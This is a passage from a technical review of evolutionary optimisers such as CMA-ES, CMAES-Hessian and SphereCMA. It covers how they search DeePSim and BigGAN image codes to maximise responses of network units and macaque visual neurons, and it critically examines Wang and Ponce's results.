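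The growth of $\lVert m \rVert$ also follows from the random walk. When the scores are random, the weighted average of the best codes moves the mean by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/\mu_{\text{eff}}}$ per generation, or 44 units when $\sigma$ is 2.31. Seventy-five perpendicular steps would take the mean $44 \times \sqrt{75} \approx 381$ units from the origin. The steps were longer at first, when $\sigma$ was higher, so the 391 units measured in the noise controls is about what one would expect. The squared length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of generations, as it does in a random walk.

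If $\sigma$ is constant and the mean follows a random walk from the origin, its squared length after $g$ generations is about $g\sigma^2 d/\mu_{\text{eff}}$. Substituting this into the formula for the angle cancels both $\sigma$ and $d$:

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{g}{g + \mu_{\text{eff}}}$$

With 40 codes per generation, $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is about 11.3, and the angle falls as follows:

| Generations completed | Images shown | Angle between two new codes |
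|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 10 | 400 | 62° |
| 25 | 1,000 | 46° |
| 50 | 2,000 | 35° |
| 75 | 3,000 | 30° |

The number of generations and the ranking weights therefore determine almost the whole schedule, and the unit's responses barely affect it. The images within a generation become more alike even when the scores are random, so their similarity, like the cosine waves, is not a sign of success. A smaller population narrows the search sooner because it has a lower $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ and fits more generations into the same number of images. The table does not apply directly to searches on neurons, which usually start from codes away from the origin.

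Wang and Ponce conclude that this gradual narrowing is one reason why CMA-ES performs well. The geometric argument is convincing, but their analysis of the search paths does not isolate the effect of the narrowing on activation. Longer codes also give images with higher contrast, which usually excite units and neurons more, so some of the rise in response during a search may come from contrast rather than a better pattern. The explanation is also specific to DeePSim, because in BigGAN making a code longer changes the content of the image too.

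### Why early and late units may behave differently

The number of directions that matter depends on the unit. Wang and Ponce took five units from each of AlexNet's eight layers, used Cholesky-CMA-ES to find a peak for each one, and calculated the 2,000 largest curvatures of the response there. The larger the curvature in a direction, the more sharply the activation changes as the code moves in that direction.

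In conv1, the first layer, the curvatures fell off steeply, so only a few directions had much effect on the response. They fell off more slowly from conv2 to conv5, and most slowly in the fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8, where Wang and Ponce estimated that hundreds to thousands of directions were relevant. The pattern was similar around random codes, so it isn't specific to the peaks. It also makes sense because an early unit responds only to a particular edge or texture in one part of the image, whereas a late unit may need many features together.

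Wang and Ponce use this to interpret the results of diagonal CMA-ES, which were relatively good in the convolutional layers and worse in the final one. They suggest that the peaks of early units are easy to find because so many directions are irrelevant, so roughly adjusting individual entries of the code is enough. For late units, the search has to get many directions right together, and these probably don't line up with individual entries.

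Their own scores only partly support this interpretation. In fc6, one of the layers with many relevant directions, the diagonal version averaged 0.43 with 20% noise and the Cholesky version 0.36, the opposite of what the interpretation predicts. The diagonal version should have had an advantage in conv2 without noise, but it scored slightly lower, at 0.82 against 0.84. It is also unclear whether a distribution whose axes differ by only 6% could have caused differences as large as those in the final layer. Running diagonal CMA-ES with its variances fixed at 1 would test the interpretation, because the differences between layers should disappear if adaptation causes them.

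The number of relevant directions may better explain why noise hurts searches most for units in late layers. The search gets 75 rankings of 40 images whatever the target is. When hundreds of directions affect the response, each ranking contains less information about any one of them, and noise can more easily hide it.

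## Restricting the search to the geometry of the generator

If CMA-ES succeeds on DeePSim codes mainly because of their geometry, an optimiser with that geometry built in should do at least as well. Wang and Ponce designed two such optimisers. CMAES-Hessian (2021) searches only along the directions in code space that change the image most, and takes shorter steps where the image changes faster. SphereCMA (2022) keeps every code the same length and narrows the search on a preset schedule. Both rely on properties of the generator, which an experimenter can measure in advance without using any of the neuron's evaluation budget.

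### Measuring how fast the image changes

CMAES-Hessian needs to know how much the image changes when the code moves slightly in any direction. In their 2021 paper, Wang and Ponce start from a distance $D$ between images and use it to define a distance between codes:

$$d(z_0, z) = D\big(G(z_0),\, G(z)\big)$$

Two codes are close by this measure if their images look alike, however different the codes themselves are. For $D$ they used LPIPS. The metric tensor at $z_0$ is then the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the squared distance:

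$$H(z_0) = \frac{\partial^2 d^2(z_0, z)}{\partial z^2}\bigg|_{z = z_0}$$

The squared distance is zero at $z_0$ and cannot be negative anywhere, so its slope there is also zero. The second derivatives therefore give the largest remaining term, and for a small step $\delta$

$$d^2(z_0, z_0 + \delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H(z_0)\,\delta$$

The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which scales all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't affect the directions. If one eigenvalue is 100 and another is 1, a small step along the first eigenvector changes the image ten times as much as an equal step along the second.

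The direct way to compute $H$ is to take the gradient $g(z)$ of the squared distance and then differentiate each of its entries. For a DeePSim code, this takes 4,096 backward passes through the network, one for each column of the matrix. Wang and Ponce avoid most of that work with Hessian-vector products. For any vector $v$,

$$Hv = \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big(v^{\mathsf T} g(z)\big) \approx \frac{g(z + \varepsilon v) - g(z - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

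The exact form needs one extra backward pass, and the approximation needs only the gradients at two nearby codes, so neither requires the full matrix. Multiplying a vector by $H$ stretches it most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Lanczos iteration, a standard method, uses a series of such products to find those eigenvectors. Finding half of DeePSim's eigenvectors this way took about a third as long as the direct method, but the method saved almost no time for BigGAN, whose codes have only 256 entries.

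A matrix computed at one code helps a search only if it also describes the codes the search visits later. To check this, Wang and Ponce computed $H$ at many random codes. They took the eigenvectors from one code, measured how fast the image changed along them at another, and compared the results with the second code's own eigenvalues. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was 0.98 in DeePSim and 0.93 in BigGAN. This agreement justified averaging the matrices entry by entry into one matrix for the whole code space.

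The agreement is much weaker without the logarithm, at 0.60 for DeePSim and 0.66 for BigGAN. The averaged matrix therefore distinguishes well between directions that change the image a lot and those that hardly change it, but it estimates the ratios among the strongest directions less accurately, so it is more reliable for deciding which directions to drop than for setting the length of each step.

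The choice of LPIPS seems to matter little. When Wang and Ponce replaced it with pixel differences or a measure of structural similarity, the entries of the new matrices correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.99. They tested this on BigGAN and two face generators, but not on DeePSim.

### Why a few hundred directions are enough

The sum of the eigenvalues has a simple meaning. If a small step is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change in the image is proportional to that sum. Wang and Ponce counted how many of the strongest directions it takes to reach a given share of it:

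| Share of the eigenvalue sum | DeePSim (4,096 directions) | BigGAN (256 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 297 (7%) | 10 (4%) |
| 99.9% | 502 (12%) | 53 (21%) |
| 99.99% | 661 (16%) | 149 (58%) |
| 99.999% | 848 (21%) | 224 (88%) |

In DeePSim, the 3,594 weakest directions together produce 0.1% of the squared change from a random step, which corresponds to about 3% of the distance. BigGAN's eigenvalues are even more concentrated at the top but then fall off more gradually, so most of its directions have a small effect rather than almost none.

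The concentration seems to come from training. Each layer of a generator stretches some directions more than others, and the effect on the image depends on all the layers combined. In BigGAN, later layers amplified the same directions as the early layers. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, this alignment disappeared. Most of the shuffled generators they tested also had more even eigenvalues.

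Almost every random step an optimiser takes changes the image by a similar amount, even though moving along most eigenvectors barely changes it, so the experimenter sees little sign of this unevenness. A random direction mixes all the eigenvectors and nearly always contains a similar share of the strong ones. Wang and Ponce show that the variance in the rate of image change across random directions is only $2/(n+2)$ times the variance among the eigenvalues, where $n$ is the number of entries in the code. For DeePSim, the standard deviation across random directions is therefore about 45 times smaller than the standard deviation among the eigenvalues.

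### How CMAES-Hessian uses the metric tensor

CMA-ES cannot learn a useful shape for its search distribution within an experiment's budget, so CMAES-Hessian builds the shape from the averaged matrix before the search begins. It sorts the eigenvectors $v_i$ by their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, keeps the top $k$ (about 500 for DeePSim) and samples codes only along those:

$$z = m + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\, u_i\, v_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

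Here $m$ is the mean code, $\sigma$ is the overall step size and $s_i$ scales the step along each eigenvector. The ranking and the update of the mean work as in ordinary CMA-ES.

Wang and Ponce describe the step size as inversely proportional to the rate of image change but give no pseudocode, so the formula for $s_i$ is not entirely clear. Setting $s_i = 1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ would make every direction contribute equally to the change in the image. But elsewhere in the paper, "rate" refers to the eigenvalue itself, which would suggest $s_i = 1/\lambda_i$ and even shorter steps along the directions that change the image most. Anyone reproducing the method should check the exponent in the original code.

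The scaling also makes it important to drop the weak directions, because otherwise the search would take its longest steps in directions that barely affect the image. In the generators that Wang and Ponce tested, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. With $s_i = 1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, the longest steps would be roughly 300 to 100,000 times as long as the shortest.

The measured benefit depends on the generator. For AlexNet units and DeePSim, Wang and Ponce reduced the search from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the maximum activation, and the search needed fewer images to make the same progress. In BigGAN, CMAES-Hessian consistently reached higher activations than ordinary CMA-ES. Their plots show the results by AlexNet layer and mark significant differences at $p < 10^{-6}$ in a paired test. Wang and Ponce don't state an average gain for either generator, so it is hard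 to judge whether the improvement is large enough to matter in practice.

The shape of the eigenvalue spectrum may explain the difference. DeePSim has thousands of directions that can be removed without real loss, but removing them cannot make better images available. BigGAN has many directions of intermediate strength, which a search would explore very slowly if its step size suited the ten strongest. Longer steps along the weaker directions could therefore help a BigGAN search reach images that ordinary CMA-ES would not find within the budget.

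The scaled steps are more likely than the reduced number of dimensions to explain the better efficiency, although the 2021 results don't separate the two effects. Even with 500 dimensions, CMA-ES would replace only about 0.6% of its starting covariance matrix in 75 generations, given 40 codes per generation and Hansen's default learning rates, so the reduction doesn't make the matrix learnable. Removing the weakest directions should also make little difference by itself, since drifting along them hardly changes the image.

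A related experiment supports the idea that the eigenvectors are useful coordinates. Wang and Ponce searched for codes that would reproduce a given picture, using Adam, a gradient method that adapts a separate step size for each coordinate. They rotated the code space so that each coordinate lay along one eigenvector, but kept all the directions. With BigGAN, the rotation reduced the average LPIPS distance to the target from 0.189 to 0.162 for photographs, and from 0.195 to 0.144 for images that BigGAN itself had made. Wang and Ponce describe the improvement as consistent, but a generator of faces reproduced its own images less well after the rotation, with the distance rising from 0.027 to 0.045.

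The same rotation might help diagonal CMA-ES, which also adapts each coordinate separately. It would add almost no computation and be easy to test on network units.

Wang and Ponce's 2026 study also tested CMAES-Hessian on living neurons, using it for some of the DeePSim searches in macaques under the name HessianCMA, with about 500 directions. They report that it was more efficient than searching the full space and did not change the outcome, which matches their result on network units.

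### Keeping the codes on a sphere

The direction of a DeePSim code affects the image more than its length does, so SphereCMA keeps all codes the same length and varies only their direction. Ordinary CMA-ES searches a narrower range of directions as its mean code gets longer. This cannot happen when the length is fixed, so Wang and Ponce had to set the range directly.

The search begins with random codes of length $R = 300$. After scoring their images, the algorithm calculates a weighted average of the best half, using the same rank weights as CMA-ES, and rescales it to length $R$. Call the result $p$, the current centre $m$, and the angle between them $\theta$. The new centre is

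$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sin\big((1 - t)\theta\big)\,m + \sin(t\theta)\,p}{\sin\theta}, \qquad t = 1.5$$

With $t = 1$, this formula would move the centre to $p$. With $t = 1.5$, the centre continues past $p$ along the same arc by half the original distance. Wang and Ponce call this spherical extrapolation.

To produce new codes, the algorithm draws random Gaussian vectors $u_i$ and removes the part of each that points along the centre:

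$$v_i = u_i - \frac{m_{\text{new}}^{\mathsf T} u_i}{\lVert m_{\text{new}} \rVert^2}\, m_{\text{new}}$$

The remaining vector $v_i$ lies in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the sphere at the centre. An exponential map then turns this direction into a point on the sphere by following the surface through a chosen angle $\varphi$:

$$z_i = R\left(\cos\varphi\,\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\lVert m_{\text{new}} \rVert} + \sin\varphi\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\right)$$

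The angle $\varphi$ is the same for every code in a generation and shrinks from one generation to the next. Wang and Ponce tried an exponential and an inverse-function schedule for shrinking it. They tuned the parameters of both in advance and then kept them fixed. The algorithm also adds the new centre to the batch as an extra candidate.

As an example, take $R = 300$ and $\varphi = 0.5$ radians, or about 29 degrees. Then

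$$300\cos 0.5 \approx 263, \qquad 300\sin 0.5 \approx 144$$

so each new code goes 263 units in the direction of the centre and 144 units across it, and its length is $\sqrt{263^2 + 144^2} \approx 300$. Spread over 4,096 entries, the sideways part has a standard deviation of about 2.25 per entry. This is close to the $\sigma$ of 2.31 at the end of an ordinary CMA-ES search.

Suppose the generation has 40 codes, not counting the extra candidate. Their sideways parts are each 144 units long and nearly perpendicular to one another, so their weighted average is only about $144/\sqrt{11.3} \approx 43$ units long, where 11.3 is the effective number of codes in the average. The part along the centre stays at 263. The average therefore lies about 0.16 radians from the old centre, and the extrapolation increases this to 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees. The next generation samples around the new centre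 with a slightly smaller $\varphi$.

A SphereCMA search of 3,000 images took 25 seconds on average, which is faster than Cholesky-CMA-ES but slower than the diagonal version.

### A clear lead, but only without noise

Wang and Ponce tested SphereCMA on the same AlexNet units as their other versions of CMA-ES. With the exponential schedule, its average normalised score was 0.596, about 7% higher than the 0.556 for Cholesky-CMA-ES. The difference was significant, but averaging their layer-by-layer scores at each noise level shows that it came from the searches without noise:

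| Noise | Cholesky | Diagonal | SphereCMA, exponential | SphereCMA, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Without noise, the exponential version scored 18.5% higher than Cholesky-CMA-ES. Its lead was largest where searches are hardest, rising from 8% in conv2 to 34% in fc6. With 20% noise, its overall lead was less than 2% and not significant. With 50% noise, it scored about 6% lower than Cholesky-CMA-ES, but this difference was also not significant. It did score significantly lower than diagonal CMA-ES at that noise level.

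The published comparison used only one model, AlexNet, and with 20% noise SphereCMA had the highest average in only one of the seven layers, fc8. A summary on Wang's website, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, overstates these results by calling SphereCMA the best algorithm "across all layers and models" both without noise and with low noise.

Both versions keep their codes on the same sphere and move the centre in the same way, but the version with the inverse schedule scored only about 2% higher than Cholesky-CMA-ES without noise, and slightly lower overall. The sphere itself therefore seems to contribute little to the noise-free advantage, most of which depends on how quickly the search narrows. This is stronger evidence that the narrowing matters than the analysis of ordinary CMA-ES paths, because only the schedule differs between the two versions.

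### Why a fixed schedule might suffer under noise

As the angle shrinks, the images in a generation become more alike, and so do the responses to them. Suppose two images have clean activations of 100 and 150. With 50% noise, the better image scores higher about 71% of the time. With activations of 100 and 110, it does so only about 55% of the time. A schedule tuned for reliable rankings could make the angle this small while the search is still far from a good image.

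*Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (Wang, 2023) describes the same problem in choosing a step size for BigGAN. If the images are too similar, the neuron's variability hides the differences between its responses to them. If they are too different, the best ones may belong to separate peaks, and averaging their codes may not produce anything useful. The best angle is therefore probably wider for a noisy neuron than for a noise-free unit.

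Ordinary CMA-ES also narrows in a way that depends little on the responses, so a fixed schedule cannot be the whole explanation. The rate of narrowing is a more likely explanation. In a random walk from the origin, the mean code turns by about $1/\sqrt{g}$ radians in generation $g$, which is 0.20 radians in generation 25 and 0.12 in generation 75. Under an exponential schedule, the turns shrink by a constant factor each generation. If the angle fell by 5% per generation (an illustrative figure, not Wang and Ponce's setting), all later turns, taken in random directions, would together move the centre only about three times as far as the current one. If noise sends the centre the wrong way early on, it may not be able to turn far enough later to recover.

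The extrapolation could make this worse. When the rankings are noisy, much of the centre's movement is random, and a rate of 1.5 makes both the random and the useful parts 50% larger.

The inverse schedule did no better than the exponential one at either noise level, which is some evidence that the rate of narrowing alone doesn't explain why ordinary CMA-ES handles noise better. But the inverse schedule also did much worse without noise, so it may have been a poor schedule. Wang and Ponce leave the explanation open. Tuning the schedule and the extrapolation rate separately at each noise level would be a good way to find it.

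This matters for experiments on neurons, whose responses resemble the noisy conditions more than the noise-free ones. Current evidence suggests that SphereCMA is a good choice for deep network units without noise, but gives no reason to expect it to reach higher firing rates than Cholesky-CMA-ES in a living neuron.

### Is a radius of 300 justified?

Wang and Ponce give two reasons for searching on a sphere of this size, but the reasons imply different radii. The first is that many generators are trained on codes drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. In a high-dimensional space, almost all such codes have a length close to $\sqrt{n}$, so they lie in a thin shell. These generators have only learned to make images from codes in that shell, and the search should therefore stay there.

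For 4,096 entries, the shell argument gives a radius of $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$, not 300. It also fits DeePSim poorly, because DeePSim was trained on fc6 activations rather than Gaussian codes. It is more relevant to generators such as StyleGAN, which are trained on Gaussian codes.

The second reason is practical and explains the value of 300. Wang and Ponce chose a length comparable to those at the end of successful searches so that the images would have high contrast from the start. The match is only rough, since the mean code in their CMA-ES searches ended with a length of about 395 and would typically have passed 300 at around generation 43 of 75.

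SphereCMA's higher activations in the noise-free tests probably don't come from higher contrast in the final images, because its final codes are shorter than those from ordinary CMA-ES. Higher contrast early in the search could still have helped. Repeating the test with several radii would show how much the choice of radius matters.

Wang and Ponce advise against fixing the code's length for two other generators, BigGAN and StyleGAN, where length also affects the content of the image. They recommend letting the search explore different lengths, but warn that ordinary CMA-ES lengthens codes through random drift, which biases the search towards the images that long codes produce. Ideally, an optimiser for these generators would change the length only when doing so increases the response.

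### What a restriction can exclude

A restricted search may improve faster because it has fewer directions to explore, but it cannot find an image outside the restriction. Wang tested the effect of an extreme restriction in two macaques by running two SphereCMA searches on the same neuron at the same time. One searched all 4,096 dimensions and the other a random 50-dimensional subspace, which changed each session. Both used 31 codes per generation, and he mixed the two sets of images together.

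SphereCMA was a useful control here because it fixes the length of the codes. In ordinary CMA-ES, random drift produces codes whose length is proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. A 50-dimensional search with the same $\sigma$ would therefore end with codes only about 11% as long as those from the full search, and its images would have much lower contrast.

Wang divided the rise in firing rate during the restricted search by the rise during the full search:

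| Recording area | Experiments | Restricted gain divided by full gain |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 23 | 1.01 |
| V4 | 19 | 0.84 |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 20 | 0.71 |

On average, restricting the search did not reduce the gain for neurons in the early areas. A random 50-dimensional subspace contains only about 1.2% of the squared length of a typical code, so it is very unlikely to include any particular image. Many different images must therefore excite these neurons about equally well. In inferotemporal cortex, the restricted search achieved only about 70% of the gain of the unrestricted search. In CaffeNet, this ratio also fell steadily from early to late layers (correlation with layer number −0.89).

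Wang reproduced the pattern with a simulated neuron whose response was a Gaussian hill in code space. The response depended on $D$ directions and was almost flat in all the others. With $D = 10$, the full and restricted searches ended at about the same level. The gap between them widened as $D$ increased and as the hill narrowed. The results on real neurons could mean that later neurons depend on more features, that they are more selective about each feature, or both.

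These losses can't be used to estimate what CMAES-Hessian would lose, because a random subspace leaves out most of every strong direction, whereas the top 500 eigenvectors of DeePSim keep nearly all the variation in the image. SphereCMA's sphere is even less restrictive, at least in DeePSim, because it removes only one degree of freedom, which mainly controls contrast.

CMAES-Hessian could still miss a good image in two ways. It relies on an average over the code space, so it may drop a direction that matters near a particular peak. It also measures change with LPIPS, and a unit may respond to changes that have low LPIPS scores. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people images from four other generators as the codes moved along different eigenvectors. Along the weakest directions, 48.5% reported any change, compared with 93.5% along the strongest, even though the steps along the strongest were 5 to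 10 times shorter. A network unit may still respond to changes that people cannot see.

Wang and Ponce's curvature analysis suggested that some late units depend on more than 500 directions, but in their 2021 tests, limiting the search to 500 directions did not lower the maximum activation. Both findings can be true if the extra directions have measurable but very small effects. Leaving them out would then reduce activation very little, and an unrestricted search with a limited budget might not have optimised them either.

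Whether a faster search justifies a smaller search space is hardest to judge for neurons in inferotemporal cortex. In Wang's experiments with the full space, searches in V1 and V2 took 12 generations on average to reach 63% of their maximum rise, compared with 21 in V4 and 29 in inferotemporal cortex. A faster search could therefore help most in inferotemporal cortex, but limiting the search to 50 dimensions also did the most harm there. A breakdown of CMAES-Hessian's results by brain area would show whether 500 well-chosen directions are enough there.

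For DeePSim, limiting the search to the top 500 directions seems reasonable when recording time is short. To check for missed images, an experimenter could run a full search alongside the restricted one on a few neurons, as Wang did, or restore the excluded directions once the response has levelled off. If the response then rises again, the cut-off was probably too strict.

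## How the choice of image generator changes the result

Restoring all 4,096 directions still leaves a search inside DeePSim's image manifold. The generator is a restriction too, and changing the optimiser cannot remove it:

$$\max_{z} f(G(z)) \;\le\; \max_{x} f(x)$$

The highest activation among the images a generator can produce may be lower than the highest among all possible images, and for a neuron, nobody knows by how much. Running the same search with a second generator gives a partial check. If the second search ends with a much higher response, the first one missed something the neuron responds to, either because the generator couldn't produce it or because the optimiser didn't find it. If both searches end at the same level, they may still both be well below the neuron's maximum.

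Wang and Ponce (2026) compared two generators, DeePSim and BigGAN, on network units and macaque neurons. Their study is the main evidence on how the choice of generator affects a search on living neurons, and it comes from the group that produced most of the evidence on optimisers.

### How DeePSim and BigGAN differ

DeePSim has a simpler architecture than BigGAN. In DeePSim, a few linear layers process the code, and up-convolution layers then enlarge a small grid of features into a picture. BigGAN uses self-attention, which combines information from distant parts of the picture, and rescales the features in its layers according to the code. Its developers trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

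A BigGAN code has 128 entries for the class and 128 for noise. Each ImageNet category has its own class vector, and vectors between two of these produce blends of the two categories. The noise entries control how an object appears, including its orientation and proportions. Even a random BigGAN code therefore tends to produce something that looks like an object, whereas a random DeePSim code produces an amorphous texture.

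Wang and Ponce measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from a trained network. If the features of the two sets have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

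A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. These are the distances to ImageNet photographs:

| Images | FID to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, with the 1,000 trained class vectors | 10 |
| THINGS, a collection of object photographs | 21.8 |
| COCO, a collection of everyday scenes | 43.6 |
| BigGAN, with random class vectors | 44 |
| DeePSim, with random codes | 197 |
| Pink noise | 380 |
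| White noise | 416 |

The usual comparison is 10 against 197, but a search isn't limited to the trained class vectors, so 44 is probably a better guide to the images BigGAN produces during a search. At 44, the images are still about as close to ImageNet as the COCO photographs are.

BigGAN produces more realistic images than DeePSim but is less flexible. When Wang and Ponce looked for codes that would reproduce random photographs, DeePSim came much closer to the originals, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed. DeePSim can also produce images unlike its training data. Nguyen and colleagues had used it to visualise units trained on cut-up photographs and on photographs with swapped colour channels. Wang and Ponce cite those results and say it is uncertain how well BigGAN can do the same.

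The two generators also need very different step sizes. For DeePSim, the starting $\sigma$ in CMA-ES was 3.0. For BigGAN, Wang and Ponce tuned it on network units. They give a range of 0.06 to 0.4 in their results, and their methods recommend 0.06 to 0.12. A random step has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the code. This gives

$$3.0 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 192 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.06 \times \sqrt{256} \approx 1$$

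so a search that used DeePSim's setting in BigGAN would begin with steps 50 times longer than the lower of these values.

### Network units respond more to DeePSim images

Wang and Ponce first compared the generators on convolutional network units that respond to the centre of the image, running ten searches per generator. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer they tested, including the final layer, which sorts images into object categories. It did so with both evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent, so a poor choice of $\sigma$ for BigGAN cannot fully explain the difference.

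The gap between DeePSim and BigGAN narrowed with depth. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it was smaller in the final layer than in any of the four earlier blocks compared. DeePSim searches also needed more generations to overtake BigGAN searches in deep layers.

Wang and Ponce attribute DeePSim's advantage to the texture bias of these networks, which rely heavily on texture when they classify objects. Another plausible explanation is that DeePSim learned to match CaffeNet's features, which are similar to those of other convolutional networks. Xiao and Kreiman suggested in 2019 that this might make DeePSim unusually suitable for activation maximisation, because the response would then be a simple function of the code, perhaps close to linear over short distances. They proposed testing this with BigGAN.

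The network results are consistent with both explanations. Repeating the comparison on networks trained to rely on shape could help separate them. If the gap remained, texture bias would be an unlikely cause. Under either explanation, DeePSim is the better choice for searches on network units when the aim is high activation.

### Paired searches in the macaque visual cortex

For the experiments on neurons, Wang and Ponce implanted electrode arrays in V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) of two male macaques. In each session, they chose one neuron and ran two searches on it at the same time, one with each generator and each with its own CMA-ES optimiser. The main text describes a random mixture of both sets of images in each generation, while the methods section describes alternating blocks. Either arrangement protects the comparison from slow drift in the recording.

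Wang and Ponce ran 170 paired sessions and kept 154, 90 from one monkey and 64 from the other. These sessions came from only 87 electrode locations, so they don't represent 154 different neurons. Wang and Ponce used 51 locations once and recorded the other 103 sessions at locations they used repeatedly, in one case nine times. Repeated sessions at one location probably give similar results, but the statistical tests treat them as independent.

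| | V1 | V4 | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired sessions | 10 | 38 | 106 |
| Successful DeePSim searches | 10 (100%) | 37 (97%) | 67 (63%) |
| Successful BigGAN searches | 0 (0%) | 20 (53%) | 65 (61%) |
| Higher response in the first generation | BigGAN | BigGAN | BigGAN |
| Higher response in the final generation | DeePSim | DeePSim | no significant difference |
| Average generations to converge, DeePSim | 10.1 | 14.3 | 22.1 |

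A search again counts as successful if the firing rate rose significantly, and the number of successes with BigGAN depends on how strict the test is. From V1 to PIT, searches with DeePSim succeeded less often and searches with BigGAN more often, until the two success rates were almost equal. In PIT, if a search succeeded with one generator, a search on the same neuron tended to succeed with the other. Wang and Ponce suggest that responsiveness and signal quality partly determined both outcomes.

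BigGAN initially led DeePSim in V1 and V4. Its images evoked the higher response in about 40% of sessions at the start, but in almost none after two or three generations. By then, DeePSim led in about 60%. In PIT, BigGAN led in more than 40% of sessions throughout.

To compare the final responses, Wang and Ponce divided each neuron's firing rates by the highest average rate in any generation of either search. In the V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final responses averaged 0.898 for DeePSim and 0.784 for BigGAN. In the PIT sessions where both succeeded, they averaged 0.821 and 0.820. Each PIT average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the true difference could still be about 0.05 in either direction. When Wang and Ponce included every PIT session with at least one successful search, BigGAN ended a little higher in one monkey ($p = 0.025$), and there was no significant difference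 in the other.

PIT neurons had similar average responses to the DeePSim and BigGAN images, but the timing differed. They responded more to the DeePSim images from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more to the BigGAN images from 110 milliseconds onwards. The scoring window included both periods, so the two differences roughly cancelled out.

### How the starting level affects success and speed

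In the 52 PIT sessions that Wang and Ponce used to compare speeds, BigGAN searches converged in 17.7 generations on average and DeePSim searches in 22.3. The main text defines convergence as reaching 80% of the maximum *increase* in activation, but the methods section defines it as reaching 80% of the maximum activation, which would favour whichever search starts at a higher activation.

Suppose two searches both approach a maximum of 1 at the same underlying rate, so that the response after $g$ generations is

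$$r(g) = 1 - (1 - s)\,e^{-g/\tau}$$

where $s$ is the starting response and $\tau$ sets the pace. The response reaches 0.8 after

$$g = \tau \ln\frac{1 - s}{0.2}$$

generations. A search that starts at 0.6 gets there after $0.69\tau$ generations, and one that starts at 0.3 takes $1.25\tau$. Under the definition in the main text, both would take $1.61\tau$. BigGAN did start higher in PIT, so under the methods definition it could seem faster even if it improved at the same rate. Wang and Ponce report that other normalisations and thresholds gave the same overall pattern, which makes it less likely that the definition explains the whole difference.

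The success counts have the opposite bias. They measure improvement, so a BigGAN search that starts with an image that already evokes a fairly strong response has less room to improve. This could have lowered BigGAN's count in PIT, where it started higher than DeePSim and ended at the same level. It doesn't explain the V1 failures, because the final responses to BigGAN images were clearly lower there.

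### Does an easy search show alignment?

Wang and Ponce interpret these results as differences in alignment between neurons and generators. If a neuron's response changes smoothly as the entries of the code change, it is easier to optimise, so the search should succeed more often, converge faster and reach a higher final response. On this view, V1 and V4 neurons are better aligned with DeePSim's textures, and PIT neurons are about equally aligned with textures and objects. They conclude that later visual areas are better able to recover the variables that describe objects, while keeping access to texture.

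They have some direct evidence of smooth tuning in BigGAN. After 55 BigGAN searches, in these two monkeys and two others, they moved away from the final code along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions and measured the response at several distances. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, the rate changed significantly along 342 directions. Along 52% of those, the response rose to a peak and fell again, usually with the peak near the final code, and along 12% it only rose or only fell. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. This suggests that many successful searches ended near a local peak. But it can't show that alignment made those searches easy, because the neurons were probably already more responsive.

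Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, and that they did not test these differences separately. Their main argument against other explanations is the trend across areas. If DeePSim were simply easier to steer, it should have had an advantage everywhere, yet the advantage disappeared in PIT. This rules out explanations that affect every neuron equally, but not the several that affect V1 neurons more than PIT neurons.

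Contrast is the most serious confound. Random drift lengthens DeePSim codes and raises the contrast of their images, so part of the rise in firing rate may come from contrast alone. BigGAN images look like photographs from the start, which may also explain their higher initial response in all three areas. One of those areas was V1, where every BigGAN search then failed. If contrast affects PIT neurons less than V1 neurons, that difference would produce the same trend that Wang and Ponce attribute to alignment.

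Contrast probably doesn't explain the whole effect in V1. In Ponce and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the angles in evolved images matched the neurons' separately measured preferences, so DeePSim searches there do find real patterns. To measure how much contrast adds, an experimenter could run a third search with shuffled scores, which would lengthen the codes in the same way, and see how much the firing rate rises.

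Code length is a weaker explanation for BigGAN's failures in V1. Its code has only 256 entries, but in Wang's earlier experiments on V1 and V2, random 50-dimensional subspaces of DeePSim raised firing rates as much as the full space did. A short code is evidently enough for these neurons if it can vary the right features of the image. However, ten directions in BigGAN's code space account for 99% of the expected squared change in the image, and having so few strong directions could still contribute to the failures.

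A simpler explanation of the V1 result is that V1 neurons respond to a small part of the image, and BigGAN cannot easily change one part without changing the object. *Neural Dynamics of Object Manifold Alignment in the Ventral Stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2024), an earlier preprint of the study, described DeePSim as controlling local image patterns and BigGAN as controlling object identity. "Local" may describe the relevant difference better than "texture". If this explanation is right, the V1 result mostly reflects what BigGAN can vary and provides little evidence about whether V1 neurons prefer textures to objects.

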